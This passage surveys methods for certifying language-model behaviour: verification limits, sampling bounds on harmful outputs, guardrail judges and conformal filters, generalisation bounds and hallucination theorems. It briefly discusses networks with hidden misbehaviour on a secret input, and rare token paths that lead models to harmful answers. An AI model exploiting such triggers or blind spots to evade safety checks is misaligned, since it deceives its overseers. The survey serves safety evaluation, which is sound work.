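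Another argument applies to every method that relies on reading a model's weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides a program's inner workings without changing what it does, is possible. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, applies this to neural networks. If someone obfuscated a network's weights, no efficient method could recover anything about the original algorithm beyond its input-output behaviour, so analysing the weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

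That description is stronger than the formal definition, which requires only that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was the original. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that the stronger property is impossible for some programs, but the weaker one still limits what can be certified. Suppose that one network always behaves well, and a second is the same except that it misbehaves on one secret input that nobody can find efficiently. After obfuscation, no efficient algorithm could tell the two apart. An efficient and sound method therefore could not certify the first network from its weights alone, because doing so would distinguish it from the second.

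A certificate for the first network can still exist. Whoever obfuscated it could publish the original network and the random numbers used, and anyone could then repeat the obfuscation and compare the results. The history of the weights can thus contain information that is infeasible to extract from the finished weights. ARC's reply to the obfuscation argument relies on this, since ARC plans to watch the training process and record each new structure as it forms. The same researcher acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of such structure. The reply also doesn't help people who receive only the finished weights, as most users of open-weight models do.

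The obfuscation argument shows that unreadable weights can exist if the cryptographers are right. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

### Hard cases and trained models

The other hardness results also rule out a method that works for every network in some class, but a developer needs a proof for only one network. The hardness proofs use networks whose weights are constructed to encode puzzles, and a trained model may contain no such structure. The theorems also allow for methods that sometimes return "inconclusive". Sälzer and colleagues note that existing transformer verifiers are all incomplete in this way, so the limits don't apply to them directly.

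Katz and colleagues proved properties of real networks despite their own hardness result. They tested their verifier on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and the input to each ReLU may be positive or negative, so a simple method might have to consider 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Their verifier splits a problem into cases only when it has to, and it could ignore many of the ReLUs. It proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. But when they asked whether a small change to any possible input could alter the output much, they succeeded only for small networks.

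Trained models aren't necessarily easy cases, however. Jiang and colleagues also proved that an idealised training procedure can learn any of the computations in their theorem from examples up to some finite length. Developers don't use that procedure, but the researchers also trained real transformers on tasks such as recognising prime numbers, and these models still worked on inputs longer than those in training. Training can evidently produce some of the complex arithmetic on which hardness proofs depend. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* suggests looking for restricted types of transformer that might be easier to verify because they can't represent the very large counters in its hardness proof.

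### Translating attention into an automaton

Another approach is to replace the transformer with something simpler. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) translate a model with one attention layer and no MLP, normalisation or position encoding into a weighted automaton, which has a fixed number of states and assigns a matrix to each token. Its output for a text is the product of a starting vector, the matrices for the tokens in order, and a final vector. Standard algorithms can check whether two such automata always give the same output.

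The first step is to compute attention one token at a time. This requires two running totals, the sum of exp(score) and the sum of exp(score) times the value vector. Dividing the second by the first at the end gives the attention output. The published formulas divide by the first total twice, which is easy to correct. More importantly, the scores depend on the last token's query, so one pair of totals is right for only one possible last token. If there is no position encoding, keeping a separate pair for every token in the vocabulary would solve this.

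The second step builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, each up to θ tokens long. Each entry is the model's output for that beginning followed by that ending. If the table has rank r, an automaton with r states can reproduce it exactly. Otherwise, singular value decomposition gives an approximate automaton. For texts of up to θ tokens, its error is at most a constant times the size of the part the approximation leaves out.

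The table grows exponentially with θ. It has about 4 million entries with two symbols and θ = 10, which is manageable, but about 6 × 10¹⁸ with 50,000 tokens and θ = 2. Agarwal and colleagues say this growth is why they haven't applied the method to a real transformer. Even with a perfect translation into a weighted automaton, some questions would be undecidable, such as whether any text of any length makes the automaton's output exceed a chosen threshold.

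### Programs that a computer can verify

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) work with C-RASP, a small programming language closely related to what transformers can learn. Its programs count how many positions so far meet some condition and compare the counts. For example, to check whether square brackets match, a program counts the opening and closing brackets. It accepts the text if closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and the two totals are equal at the end.

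The researchers translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems that already has powerful verification tools. One of them, Kind2, then tries to prove that two programs accept the same texts, or that one accepts only texts the other accepts. A successful proof covers texts of every length. Verifying C-RASP programs is undecidable in general, so Kind2 can't succeed every time.

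They tested this on 18 simple tasks, such as matching brackets or deciding which of two letters is more common. In one experiment, a search program looked for a simpler version of a known program. Kind2 checked each candidate, and if it found a text on which the two programs differed, the search added that text to its examples and tried again. This produced a provably equivalent program for 15 of the 18 tasks within the 300-second limit, with total verification times of 10 to 91 seconds. In a harder experiment, the search had only 1,000 labelled examples and a partial specification, and it succeeded on 11 tasks.

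Some of the failures occur because C-RASP can't express the task, as with parity. For every such task, the best program that the search found was right on less than 80% of the training examples.

Jiang and colleagues learn the programs directly from examples instead of extracting them from trained transformers. They know of no practical way to extract them, because existing translations start from idealised models. In theory, every C-RASP program can be translated into an equivalent transformer. The proofs therefore cover programs that an idealised transformer could run, but not existing trained transformers.

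## Bounding the probability of an output by sampling

Most guarantees for full-size language models come from running the model and counting its outputs. These methods treat the model largely as a black box, so its size and depth affect only how much compute each run takes. Unlike bounds on a model's average loss over new text, they do not need access to the training data. But most of the guarantees hold only with a stated confidence, such as 99%, and nearly all depend on which prompts the tester uses.

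### From a count of failures to an interval

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt with unknown probability q. If a tester samples n answers independently, the probability that none is harmful is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls quickly as q grows. If q were 1%, the probability of seeing no harmful answers in 10,000 samples would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so a tester who sees none can rule out a q of 1%.

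In 1934 the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson turned this reasoning into an interval. At 99% confidence, it allows a 0.5% chance of error at each end. With no failures, the upper limit is the value of q at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 0.5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.005, so q = 1 − 0.005^(1/n) ≈ 5.3/n

After 10,000 clean answers, the limit is 0.00053. The model may therefore still fail about 5 times in 10,000.

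If x of the answers are harmful, the upper limit is the value of q at which the probability of getting x or fewer harmful answers is 0.5%. The lower limit is the value of q at which the probability of getting x or more is 0.5%. For example, four harmful answers in 10,000 give an interval from 0.7 to 12.6 in 10,000.

The upper limit falls below the true q only when the tester sees so few failures that a count that low or lower had a probability under 0.5%. Whatever q is, this happens at most 0.5% of the time, and the lower limit likewise exceeds q at most 0.5% of the time. The interval therefore misses q at most 1% of the time. This argument uses no approximation and assumes nothing about the model, but it requires independent samples and a sample size chosen in advance. A tester who stops sampling when the interval looks good can't claim 99% confidence.

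### Billions of clean samples

The bound after n clean answers is about 5.3/n, so a bound of one in a billion takes about 5.3 billion clean answers. If one answer is harmful, it takes about 7.4 billion answers in total.

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) gives an example of such a target, for a service that answers ten requests a second and whose operator can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. The probability that an answer is off-topic then has to be around one in a billion (more exactly, three in a billion). At ten answers a second, collecting 5.3 billion samples would take 17 years.

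Small samples can miss real failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one answer per request at temperature zero, a classifier labelled 1.6% of the answers harmful. After 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0, the model had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

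Researchers can estimate small probabilities with far fewer samples if they give up the guarantee. Angell and colleagues use white-box access to sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, and estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. To estimate how often a model produces an extremely long answer, the program finds a length exceeded by the answers to only a small share of prompts, say a tenth. It then varies those prompts and finds a greater length that a tenth of the new answers exceed, and so on. Three steps correspond to a probability of one in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 answers for an estimate, and their tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

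Estimates like these can distinguish between models that look equally good on ordinary tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares models that are all more than 99.9% accurate and finds that their estimated failure rates differ by up to a factor of 2.4.

### Adding up harmful branches

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch is a possible next token. The probability that an answer starts with a given sequence of tokens is the product of the probabilities along that path. Nazeri and colleagues use this tree to find a lower bound on the probability of harm that holds with certainty. Their program extends branches token by token and passes each partial answer to a classifier. If the classifier labels a partial answer harmful, the program adds its probability to the lower bound and stops extending it, because they define any answer with a harmful beginning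 as harmful.

Suppose the program has found one harmful beginning with a probability of 0.002 and another, on a separate branch, with a probability of 0.0005. No answer can begin in both ways, so the probabilities add up to 0.0025. Unexplored branches can only increase this total, so the true probability is at least 0.0025, and the user can stop the search at any time and still have a valid lower bound. The bound has no confidence level because the program reads the probabilities directly from the model instead of estimating them from a sample.

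The search favours branches that look suspect. If it picks the wrong ones, the bound is lower but still valid. However, the final phase of the published pseudocode doesn't remove a branch after counting it, so a program that followed it literally could count the same branch twice and report a total that is too high.

Nazeri and colleagues tested three models on requests for dangerous information. Each method could generate about 1,000 tokens in total. The table gives the results at temperature 1.0 when the model samples each token from the 20 most probable. The sampling column shows the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval.

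| Model | Request | Sampling | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Ingredients of an explosive, for peaceful use | 0 to 28.4% | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | 0 to 5.2% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Software for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 0 to 9.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ways to rob a bank | 0 to 11.9% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | 0 to 6.8% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
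| Llama 3.1 8B | Ways to rob a bank | 0.06% to 13.1% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Software for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 2.7% to 23.5% | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first five rows, sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower limit is zero, but the tree search did find some. The highest bound in the table means that Llama 3.2 3B gives a harmful answer to that request on average at least once in about 2.5 million tries, which could matter for a popular service. The bound for Phi-4 is one in 33 trillion, too small to matter in practice. However, the search found that one unusual opening token is always among Phi-4's ten most probable, and that the model goes on to give harmful answers once this token appears, though ordinary sampling would almost never pick it.

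Sampling did better in the last two rows. For the Wi-Fi request, its lower limit is nearly 50 trillion times as high as the tree search's, so the tree search evidently missed nearly all of the harmful probability. A tester can run both methods, since sampling works better for common failures and the tree search can reveal rare ones.

### What a lower bound leaves open

A lower bound on the probability of harmful output can show that a model is dangerous but can't show that it is safe, because a low bound may mean either that harmful outputs are rare or that the search missed them. For Llama 3.2 3B and the explosive, the true probability could be one in 2.5 million or one in 20.

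The bound also depends on the classifier. In most of these experiments, the classifier was a short list of words, and any answer containing one counted as harmful. For one of the bank robbery requests, the list included "gun" and "fire", so a refusal that mentioned guns would count as harmful. Another answer labelled harmful was a circular recipe that listed the explosive as one of its own ingredients.

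Testers can measure a classifier's errors with the same statistics. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for language models that screen other models' inputs. The method counts the known attacks that the screening model misses and calculates a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the miss rate. Picking the best-performing of several candidate instructions for the screening model would bias this limit, so the method divides the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. If a single candidate misses none of 1,000 attacks, the one-sided limit at 95% confidence is 0.30%. With 100 candidates, the limit for a candidate that misses none rises to 0.76%.

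In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) bound the probability of harm from above and below by also adding up the probabilities of the branches that the classifier labels harmless. If harmful branches hold 15% of the probability and harmless ones 60%, the true probability of harm lies between 15% and 40%. Their program always extends the most probable unresolved branch. They prove that no other order can resolve every branch above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model.

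Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights on 300 adversarial prompts for each of three tasks. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of a bad answer is provably above 10%, and as safe if it is provably 10% or less. In the test for toxic language, Gemma 3 12B was risky on 281 prompts and safe on one, with 18 undecided. Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 and safe on 142. Each prompt took about two minutes. They also ran Nazeri and colleagues' method on 50 of the toxicity prompts for Gemma, with a similar amount of computation. It proved 20 of them risky, while BEAVER proved 47 risky.

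"Safe" is a weak label here, since it permits one toxic answer in ten, and the answers are at most 32 tokens long. Tighter bounds soon require much more computation. For Qwen3-4B, lowering the probability below which branches stay unresolved from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 took seven times as many runs of the model and reduced the unresolved share only from 22% to 18%.

Refusals are particularly hard to certify because a model can phrase them in many ways, each with a tiny probability. In another test, a reasoning model decided to refuse in 301 of its chains of thought, but BEAVER could prove the answer that followed safe in only one of those cases.

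### Filtering answers with a calibrated threshold

Conformal methods filter or withhold a model's answers to keep the error rate below a chosen level, rather than measuring how often the model fails. Mohri and Hashimoto developed a version for factual claims in 2024, and *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) sets out its steps. A program splits an answer into claims and gives each one a confidence score, for example by asking the model how sure it is. It then deletes every claim whose score is too low.

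The tester sets the threshold using calibration cases, which are questions with known answers. The model answers each question, and the tester records the highest score of any false claim in the answer. A threshold at that score would have removed every false claim from that answer.

The tester then sorts these scores from lowest to highest. With n calibration cases and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position

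⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and a permitted error rate of 10%, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the tester takes the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.82, the filter keeps only claims that score above 0.82.

This works because, if a new question comes from the same source as the 99 calibration questions, its highest false-claim score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The score has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90, in which case the filter removes every false claim from the answer. According to *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026), the general guarantee also includes an upper bound, which is 91% in this example.

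The rule is valid even if the confidence scores are poor, but the filter then deletes more true claims. The rule can't guarantee very small error rates without a great deal of data. With 99 calibration cases, the strictest level is 1%, which sets the threshold at the highest score. An error rate of one in a billion would require nearly a billion cases.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. For any one set of 99 cases, the actual success rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

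An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) warns that a filter can meet its target while keeping too few claims to be useful, and that the average can hide weaker protection for some groups. If one question in ten is hard, a filter that succeeds on 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones has an overall success rate of 90%.

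Someone also has to decide which claims are false. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) allows another trained model to do this, and the guarantee then depends on how that model labels the claims.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tests a related method that withholds whole answers. The models state how confident they are, and the system releases only answers above a threshold, using Clopper-Pearson limits to certify that no more than 20% of the released answers are wrong. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-14B could answer 99.8% of the questions, with an observed error rate of 8.1%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it could answer only 43.6%, with an error rate of 14.2%. The method also certified a threshold for Qwen2.5-7B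 on ARC, but not for any other combination of model and test. It certified none with a limit of 10%, because even an observed error rate of 8.1% was too close to that limit for the number of calibration questions available.

### Certifying a distribution of prompts

A bound for one prompt is weak evidence about a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

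Testers can cover more than one prompt by specifying a distribution of prompts, drawing a random sample from it and applying the Clopper-Pearson interval to the results. Wadhwa and colleagues combine this method with their tree bounds. Their toxicity distribution contains 5,000 prompts, made by pairing each of 50 requests with 100 adversarial instructions. Llama 3.3 70B was provably risky on 279 of the 300 prompts they drew, so with 95% confidence it is risky on at least 89% of the distribution. For Qwen3-4B, the lower bound is 14%.

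These are again lower bounds on risk because the method counts undecided prompts as not risky. The populations are also small. At the reported speed, checking all 5,000 prompts would take about six hours and make the statistics unnecessary. Sampling is more useful for distributions too large to list.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) applies the same interval to AI agents that choose which software tool to use. It runs 1,000 trials under a declared distribution and calculates an upper limit on how often the agent succeeds. *Lumos* (2025) includes a language-model prompt for turning a plain-English description of such a test into a program that draws the samples and prints the interval.

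### When the inputs change

These statistical guarantees no longer hold if the inputs come from a different source, or if an attacker searches for the rare prompts on which the model fails.

A shift can have a large effect. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral* also tests thresholds on TruthfulQA after choosing them on ARC to keep errors below 20%. Llama 3.1 8B exceeded the limit by 29.6 percentage points, so about half of its accepted answers were wrong. Qwen2.5-14B exceeded it by only 1.3 points. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), researchers added plausible false claims to the test answers but not to the calibration cases. The share of fully correct answers fell sharply, to below the level the method was supposed to guarantee. A much stricter target helped, but the filter then deleted much of the useful content.

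One approach is to give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) measures this resemblance by comparing vectors that represent each prompt's meaning. On MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects, this method came closer to its target than the standard one when the subject changed. The method can't help much if no calibration case resembles the new inputs.

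Another approach is to test on what people really ask. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company replays recent conversations with a new model in place of the old one and counts undesired behaviour in the new replies. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of behaviour. The predicted rates typically differed from those after release by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were around tenfold. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of the replayed conversations to be evaluations, which is close to the 5.4% it judged to be evaluations among real ones.

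These predictions are estimates with no guarantee. OpenAI says that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and that people may use a more capable model differently.

Replaying ordinary conversations doesn't protect against an attacker, who can choose any input. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies a detector of harmful prompts against limited changes, such as a few altered tokens or some text added at the end. The method runs the detector on random variations of a prompt, calculates a Clopper-Pearson lower limit on how often the detector flags them, and uses that limit to derive how much an attacker could change the prompt without evading detection. It takes a million samples per prompt, and a full set of certificates for 50 prompts took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

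Emde and colleagues offer a bound that holds for every possible prompt, but they have to change the system to get it. They add a second, smaller model, the guide, which they train only on text about the permitted topic. The main model proposes an answer y to the prompt x, and the system compares its probability L(y|x) with the probability G(y) that the guide gives the same text. If the ratio is too large, the system rejects the answer and tries again, up to T times, before it declines to respond. For an answer of N tokens, the largest permitted ratio is 2^(kN), where k is a setting. The probability that the whole system produces y is then at most

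T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The system rejects an output y if the main model's probability of producing it exceeds 2^(kN) · G(y), where G(y) is the guide's probability of y. Because the system makes at most T attempts, it returns y with a probability of at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). The guide does not take the prompt as input, so an attacker cannot change G(y) by changing the prompt. For example, if the guide gives an off-topic answer of 20 tokens a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, and the permitted ratio is 10 per token, or 10²⁰ for the whole answer, the system returns that exact answer with a probability of at most T × 10⁻⁴⁰.

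The bound applies to one exact text at a time, and there are far too many off-topic texts to check. Summing the bounds over all off-topic answers of 20 tokens gives T × 10²⁰ times the guide's total probability of producing any of them. The sum is useful only if that total probability is well below 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to confirm by sampling. Emde and colleagues therefore certify a finite collection of off-topic answers and use it to approximate the full set. The method suits a chatbot with a narrow subject, because a guide for a general-purpose assistant would have to give a reasonable probability to almost any text.

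## Bounds derived from the training data

Theorems can also start from a model's training text and the quantity that training reduces, instead of from samples of the finished model's output on chosen prompts. Some of these theorems show that a model will predict new text nearly as well as it predicted its training text. Others show that a model that has learned the statistics of its training text must produce some false statements.

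Training reduces a quantity called the loss. At each position in a text, the loss is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of ten. An average loss of k bits is as bad as picking at random from 2ᵏ tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so random guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits, and any upper bound on the loss above that is vacuous.

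### Compressed size and luck

A low training loss does not by itself prove that a model will predict new text well. If a million people each guess the results of 20 coin tosses, there is a better than even chance that somebody gets all 20 right, although nobody can predict the next toss. Training likewise picks one setting of the weights from an enormous number, and that setting may fit the training text partly by luck.

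Hoeffding's inequality limits the luck for a model that somebody fixed before seeing the data. If every loss lies within a range of width Δ, the chance that the average over m independent samples falls more than t below the true average is at most exp(−2mt²/Δ²). To cover a model chosen afterwards, the proof divides the permitted chance of error, δ, among all possible models. A model that compresses to C bits gets a share of roughly δ/2ᶜ, and the shares add up to no more than δ. Setting the exponential equal to this share and solving for t gives

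true loss ≤ training loss + Δ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

A further term, 2 ln C, accounts for recording the length of the compressed file and is negligible for large models. The compression format must not depend on the data, but the model can.

Suppose a model compresses to C = 8 million bits, or one megabyte, and is trained on 100 million independent samples. Then C ln 2 is about 5.5 million, and allowing a 1% chance of error adds 4.6. Dividing the total by 200 million, twice the number of samples, gives 0.028, whose square root is 0.17. The true loss therefore exceeds the training loss by at most 0.17 times the loss's range. Halving this gap takes four times as much data or a compressed model a quarter of the size.

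This formula is a simple version of the PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds. A standard PAC-Bayes bound covers a model drawn at random from a distribution over weights, and its penalty depends on how far that distribution is from one fixed in advance. The simple version applies directly to a single trained model. Older theories were based on how many different datasets a type of network could fit, so they gave vacuous bounds for large networks, which can fit even random labels.

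### The first useful limits for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, had to solve two problems to apply the formula to text. First, the loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero, so they mixed the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution. If the uniform part has a weight of 10%, the loss on any token is at most 18.9 bits, and the mixing raises it by at most 0.15 bits. Second, the tokens in a text depend on one another, so they counted each document as one sample, which left them with far fewer samples than tokens.

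With so few samples, the model had to be extremely compressible. Training started from random weights generated from a known seed and changed them only through a short list of numbers, which a fixed formula expands into changes to the attention matrices and the final matrix. The compressed file needs only the list and a few settings, because anyone can regenerate the rest. The table shows the results for GPT-2 small in bits per token.

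| Version | Measured loss on new text | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.35 | 70.76 |
| Training through a short list | 10.53 | 12.12 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The useful bound applies to a compressed model that nobody would use in practice, since its text is often ungrammatical. A loss of 4.35 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 10.53 bits to choosing among about 1,500.

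For four larger models, with up to 849 million weights, the limits were between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. Lotfi and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models generalise better and don't merely repeat their training data. The evidence is weak, since the five limits differ by only 0.17 bits and the limits on how often the model's top choice is wrong don't improve steadily with size. But the researchers tuned the smallest model most carefully, so better limits for the larger ones may exist.

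Sampling gives a much tighter limit without compression. If the ordinary model has an average loss of 4.35 bits on 10,000 new documents, the loss of its smoothed version is below about 4.7 bits, with 95% confidence. Compression bounds are mainly useful for explaining why performance on the training text carries over to new text. It carries over because the model is simple relative to the amount of data.

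### Counting tokens instead of documents

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats every token as a sample. At each position, it takes the difference between the actual loss and the loss expected given the preceding text. This difference averages zero whatever the preceding text is. Azuma's inequality bounds the sum of such differences much as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent samples, so the formula stays almost the same, with m now the number of tokens.

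With billions of samples, rounding the weights of an ordinary trained model to a few bits each compresses it enough to give a meaningful limit. For GPT-2 small, the limit was 7.61 bits, and the rounded model still writes grammatical text. Limits also exist for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, based on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. Random guessing over the LLaMA 2 vocabulary would give 14.97 bits.

| Model | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits | 4 bits |
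|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |

The rounded and smoothed models are close to models that people use, because many users run rounded versions to save memory. The proof covers only the rounded and smoothed version, not the original weights. The bounds hold even though Meta hasn't published the training data for LLaMA 2, because the formula applies to every model at once, whether or not a model was fitted to these particular tokens.

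The bounds get worse as the models get larger, even though larger models predict text better. At two bits per weight, the formula adds a penalty of about 0.064 times the range for the smallest model and 0.20 times for the largest, or about 1.2 and 3.6 bits when the range is 18 bits. By this rough estimate, the measured loss is around 3 bits for the smallest model and 2.5 for the largest, so the penalty grows by more than the loss falls.

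Counting tokens also restricts the limit to passages already in the dataset, with the next token drawn afresh. Lotfi and colleagues argue that many passages can continue in many ways, so a model can't do well on fresh continuations by memorising the one it saw. They also estimated the loss on fresh continuations for GPT-2 models of four sizes and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tests. However, four models are very few, and the correlation was measured for the loss itself, not the proven limit. For GPT-2, the limit rises from 7.61 bits at 124 million weights to 10.47 at 774 million.

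A comparison with simple word statistics is more persuasive. The researchers computed the same kind of limit for programs that predict a token by counting what followed the previous few tokens in the training text. The best of these limits was 10.5 bits, with one previous token. With four, the table of counts became so large that the limit rose to 22.4 bits. A GPT-2 model restricted to four previous tokens had a limit of 7.9 bits, so it must describe the patterns much more compactly.

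In antibody design, the restriction to known passages matters less, because biologists often start from a known sequence and change some of its amino acids. For a 94-million-weight model of antibody sequences, the limit was 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for random guessing.

Like other average-case guarantees, these limits allow arbitrarily bad results on rare prompts. They don't bound how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, and they don't apply to text from a different source. Adapting a model for conversation can slightly worsen its limit on ordinary text. For the smallest LLaMA 2 model, the limit is 4.28 bits for the base version and 4.54 for the chat version.

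### Growing the model and the data together

Developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation is to use about 20 training tokens per weight. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models that follow this rule. At a fixed number of bits per weight, these models all have the same compressed size per training token.

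They also replaced Azuma's inequality with one that takes into account how much the losses vary. With c for the compressed size per training token, their limit is

true loss ≤ training loss + c ln V + s√c + √(2c) + rounding loss

Here V is the vocabulary size, and s measures how far the losses deviate from what the model's own probabilities predict. The √(2c) term accounts for smoothing. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. In the paper's typical example, c is about 1/9 and ln V is about 11. The largest term is then 11/9, or 1.2 nats, while the square root in the earlier formula would give about 2.6.

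In the example, adding the total gap of 1.8 nats to the training loss of about 2 nats gives a limit of 5.5 bits on the loss. The measured loss is 2.9 bits, and random guessing would give 15.6 bits. The limit applies to a smoothed and rounded model on passages from its training text.

The researchers evaluated the formula on the Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million weights or more, after rounding each model to four bits per weight. They left out the largest, with 12 billion weights, because it didn't round properly. The limit improves with size, but not because of its two largest terms, which add about 2 nats at every size. According to their fitted curve, the term for variation in the losses falls from about 0.28 nats at 70 million weights to 0.12 at 7 billion. The rounding loss also falls.

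To get a larger improvement, Finzi and colleagues used the course of a model's training to estimate how much information the model contains. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of text using the network's probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both train on it in the same way. They repeat this with each new piece until the receiver has all the text and the final model. The information in the model is estimated as the total length of the encoded message minus the length of the same text encoded using the final model.

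The information estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. At the sizes tested, it gives worse limits than rounding does, but these limits improve faster as models grow, and the estimate should fall below the rounded file size at 20 to 30 billion weights. However, the method assumes that the final model gives nearly the shortest possible encoding of the text, which nobody has proved. Its figures are therefore estimates, unlike those based on the size of an actual file.

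### A theorem about idealised text

None of these limits depends on the model being a transformer. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, analyse multi-layer transformers with softmax attention, trained on text from a mathematical model of language in which the probability of the next token depends on general rules of language shared by all documents and on a hidden context that differs between documents. The transformer has to infer this context from the document.

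The theorem limits how far the loss of the best-fitting transformer exceeds that of a perfect predictor that is told the hidden context. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

V/n + n^(−a) + T^(−b) + V^(−d)

where n is the number of documents and T is their length. The V/n term is the cost of learning the token embeddings. The next two are the costs of learning the general rules and the context of a single document, and the last arises because the vocabulary is finite. The exponents depend on how smoothly the probabilities vary and how many dimensions the embeddings have. Suppose that the general rules depend on two previous tokens with ten-dimensional embeddings, and that the smoothness parameter is 1. Then a is 1/11, and halving the second term takes 2,048 times as many documents.

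Unlike the token-based limits, this result covers entirely new documents. But it gives only a rate, with unknown constants, so it doesn't provide a figure in bits to compare with a trained model's loss. It also assumes that training finds the best possible weights. Kong and colleagues say they don't intend their language model to generate text. Their assumptions rule out the large differences in probability found in real text, where a few tokens are usually far more probable than all the others.

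### Facts that appear only once

Even a language model that is excellent at predicting text may hallucinate, which means it produces plausible but false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often a certain type of model does this, even if its training text contains no errors.

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. Suppose that ten documents each report one such fact, and three of the facts appear only once. If someone removes a document at random, its fact has a 3 in 10 chance of being missing from the other nine. A new document should therefore report an unseen fact about 30% of the time. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.

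A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, the statements to which it gives a probability of one in a million must have an average frequency of one in a million in real text. A calibrated model must therefore reserve about 30% of its output for facts it hasn't seen. It can't distinguish these from the far more numerous plausible falsehoods, so nearly all of that 30% will be false. The model may perfectly reproduce the facts that appeared once, which matter here only because their number indicates how many facts are unseen.

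The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text is true, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and equally common on average. With probability at least 1 − δ,

false share ≥ once-only share − miscalibration − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

where r is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones, n is the number of documents, and miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies.

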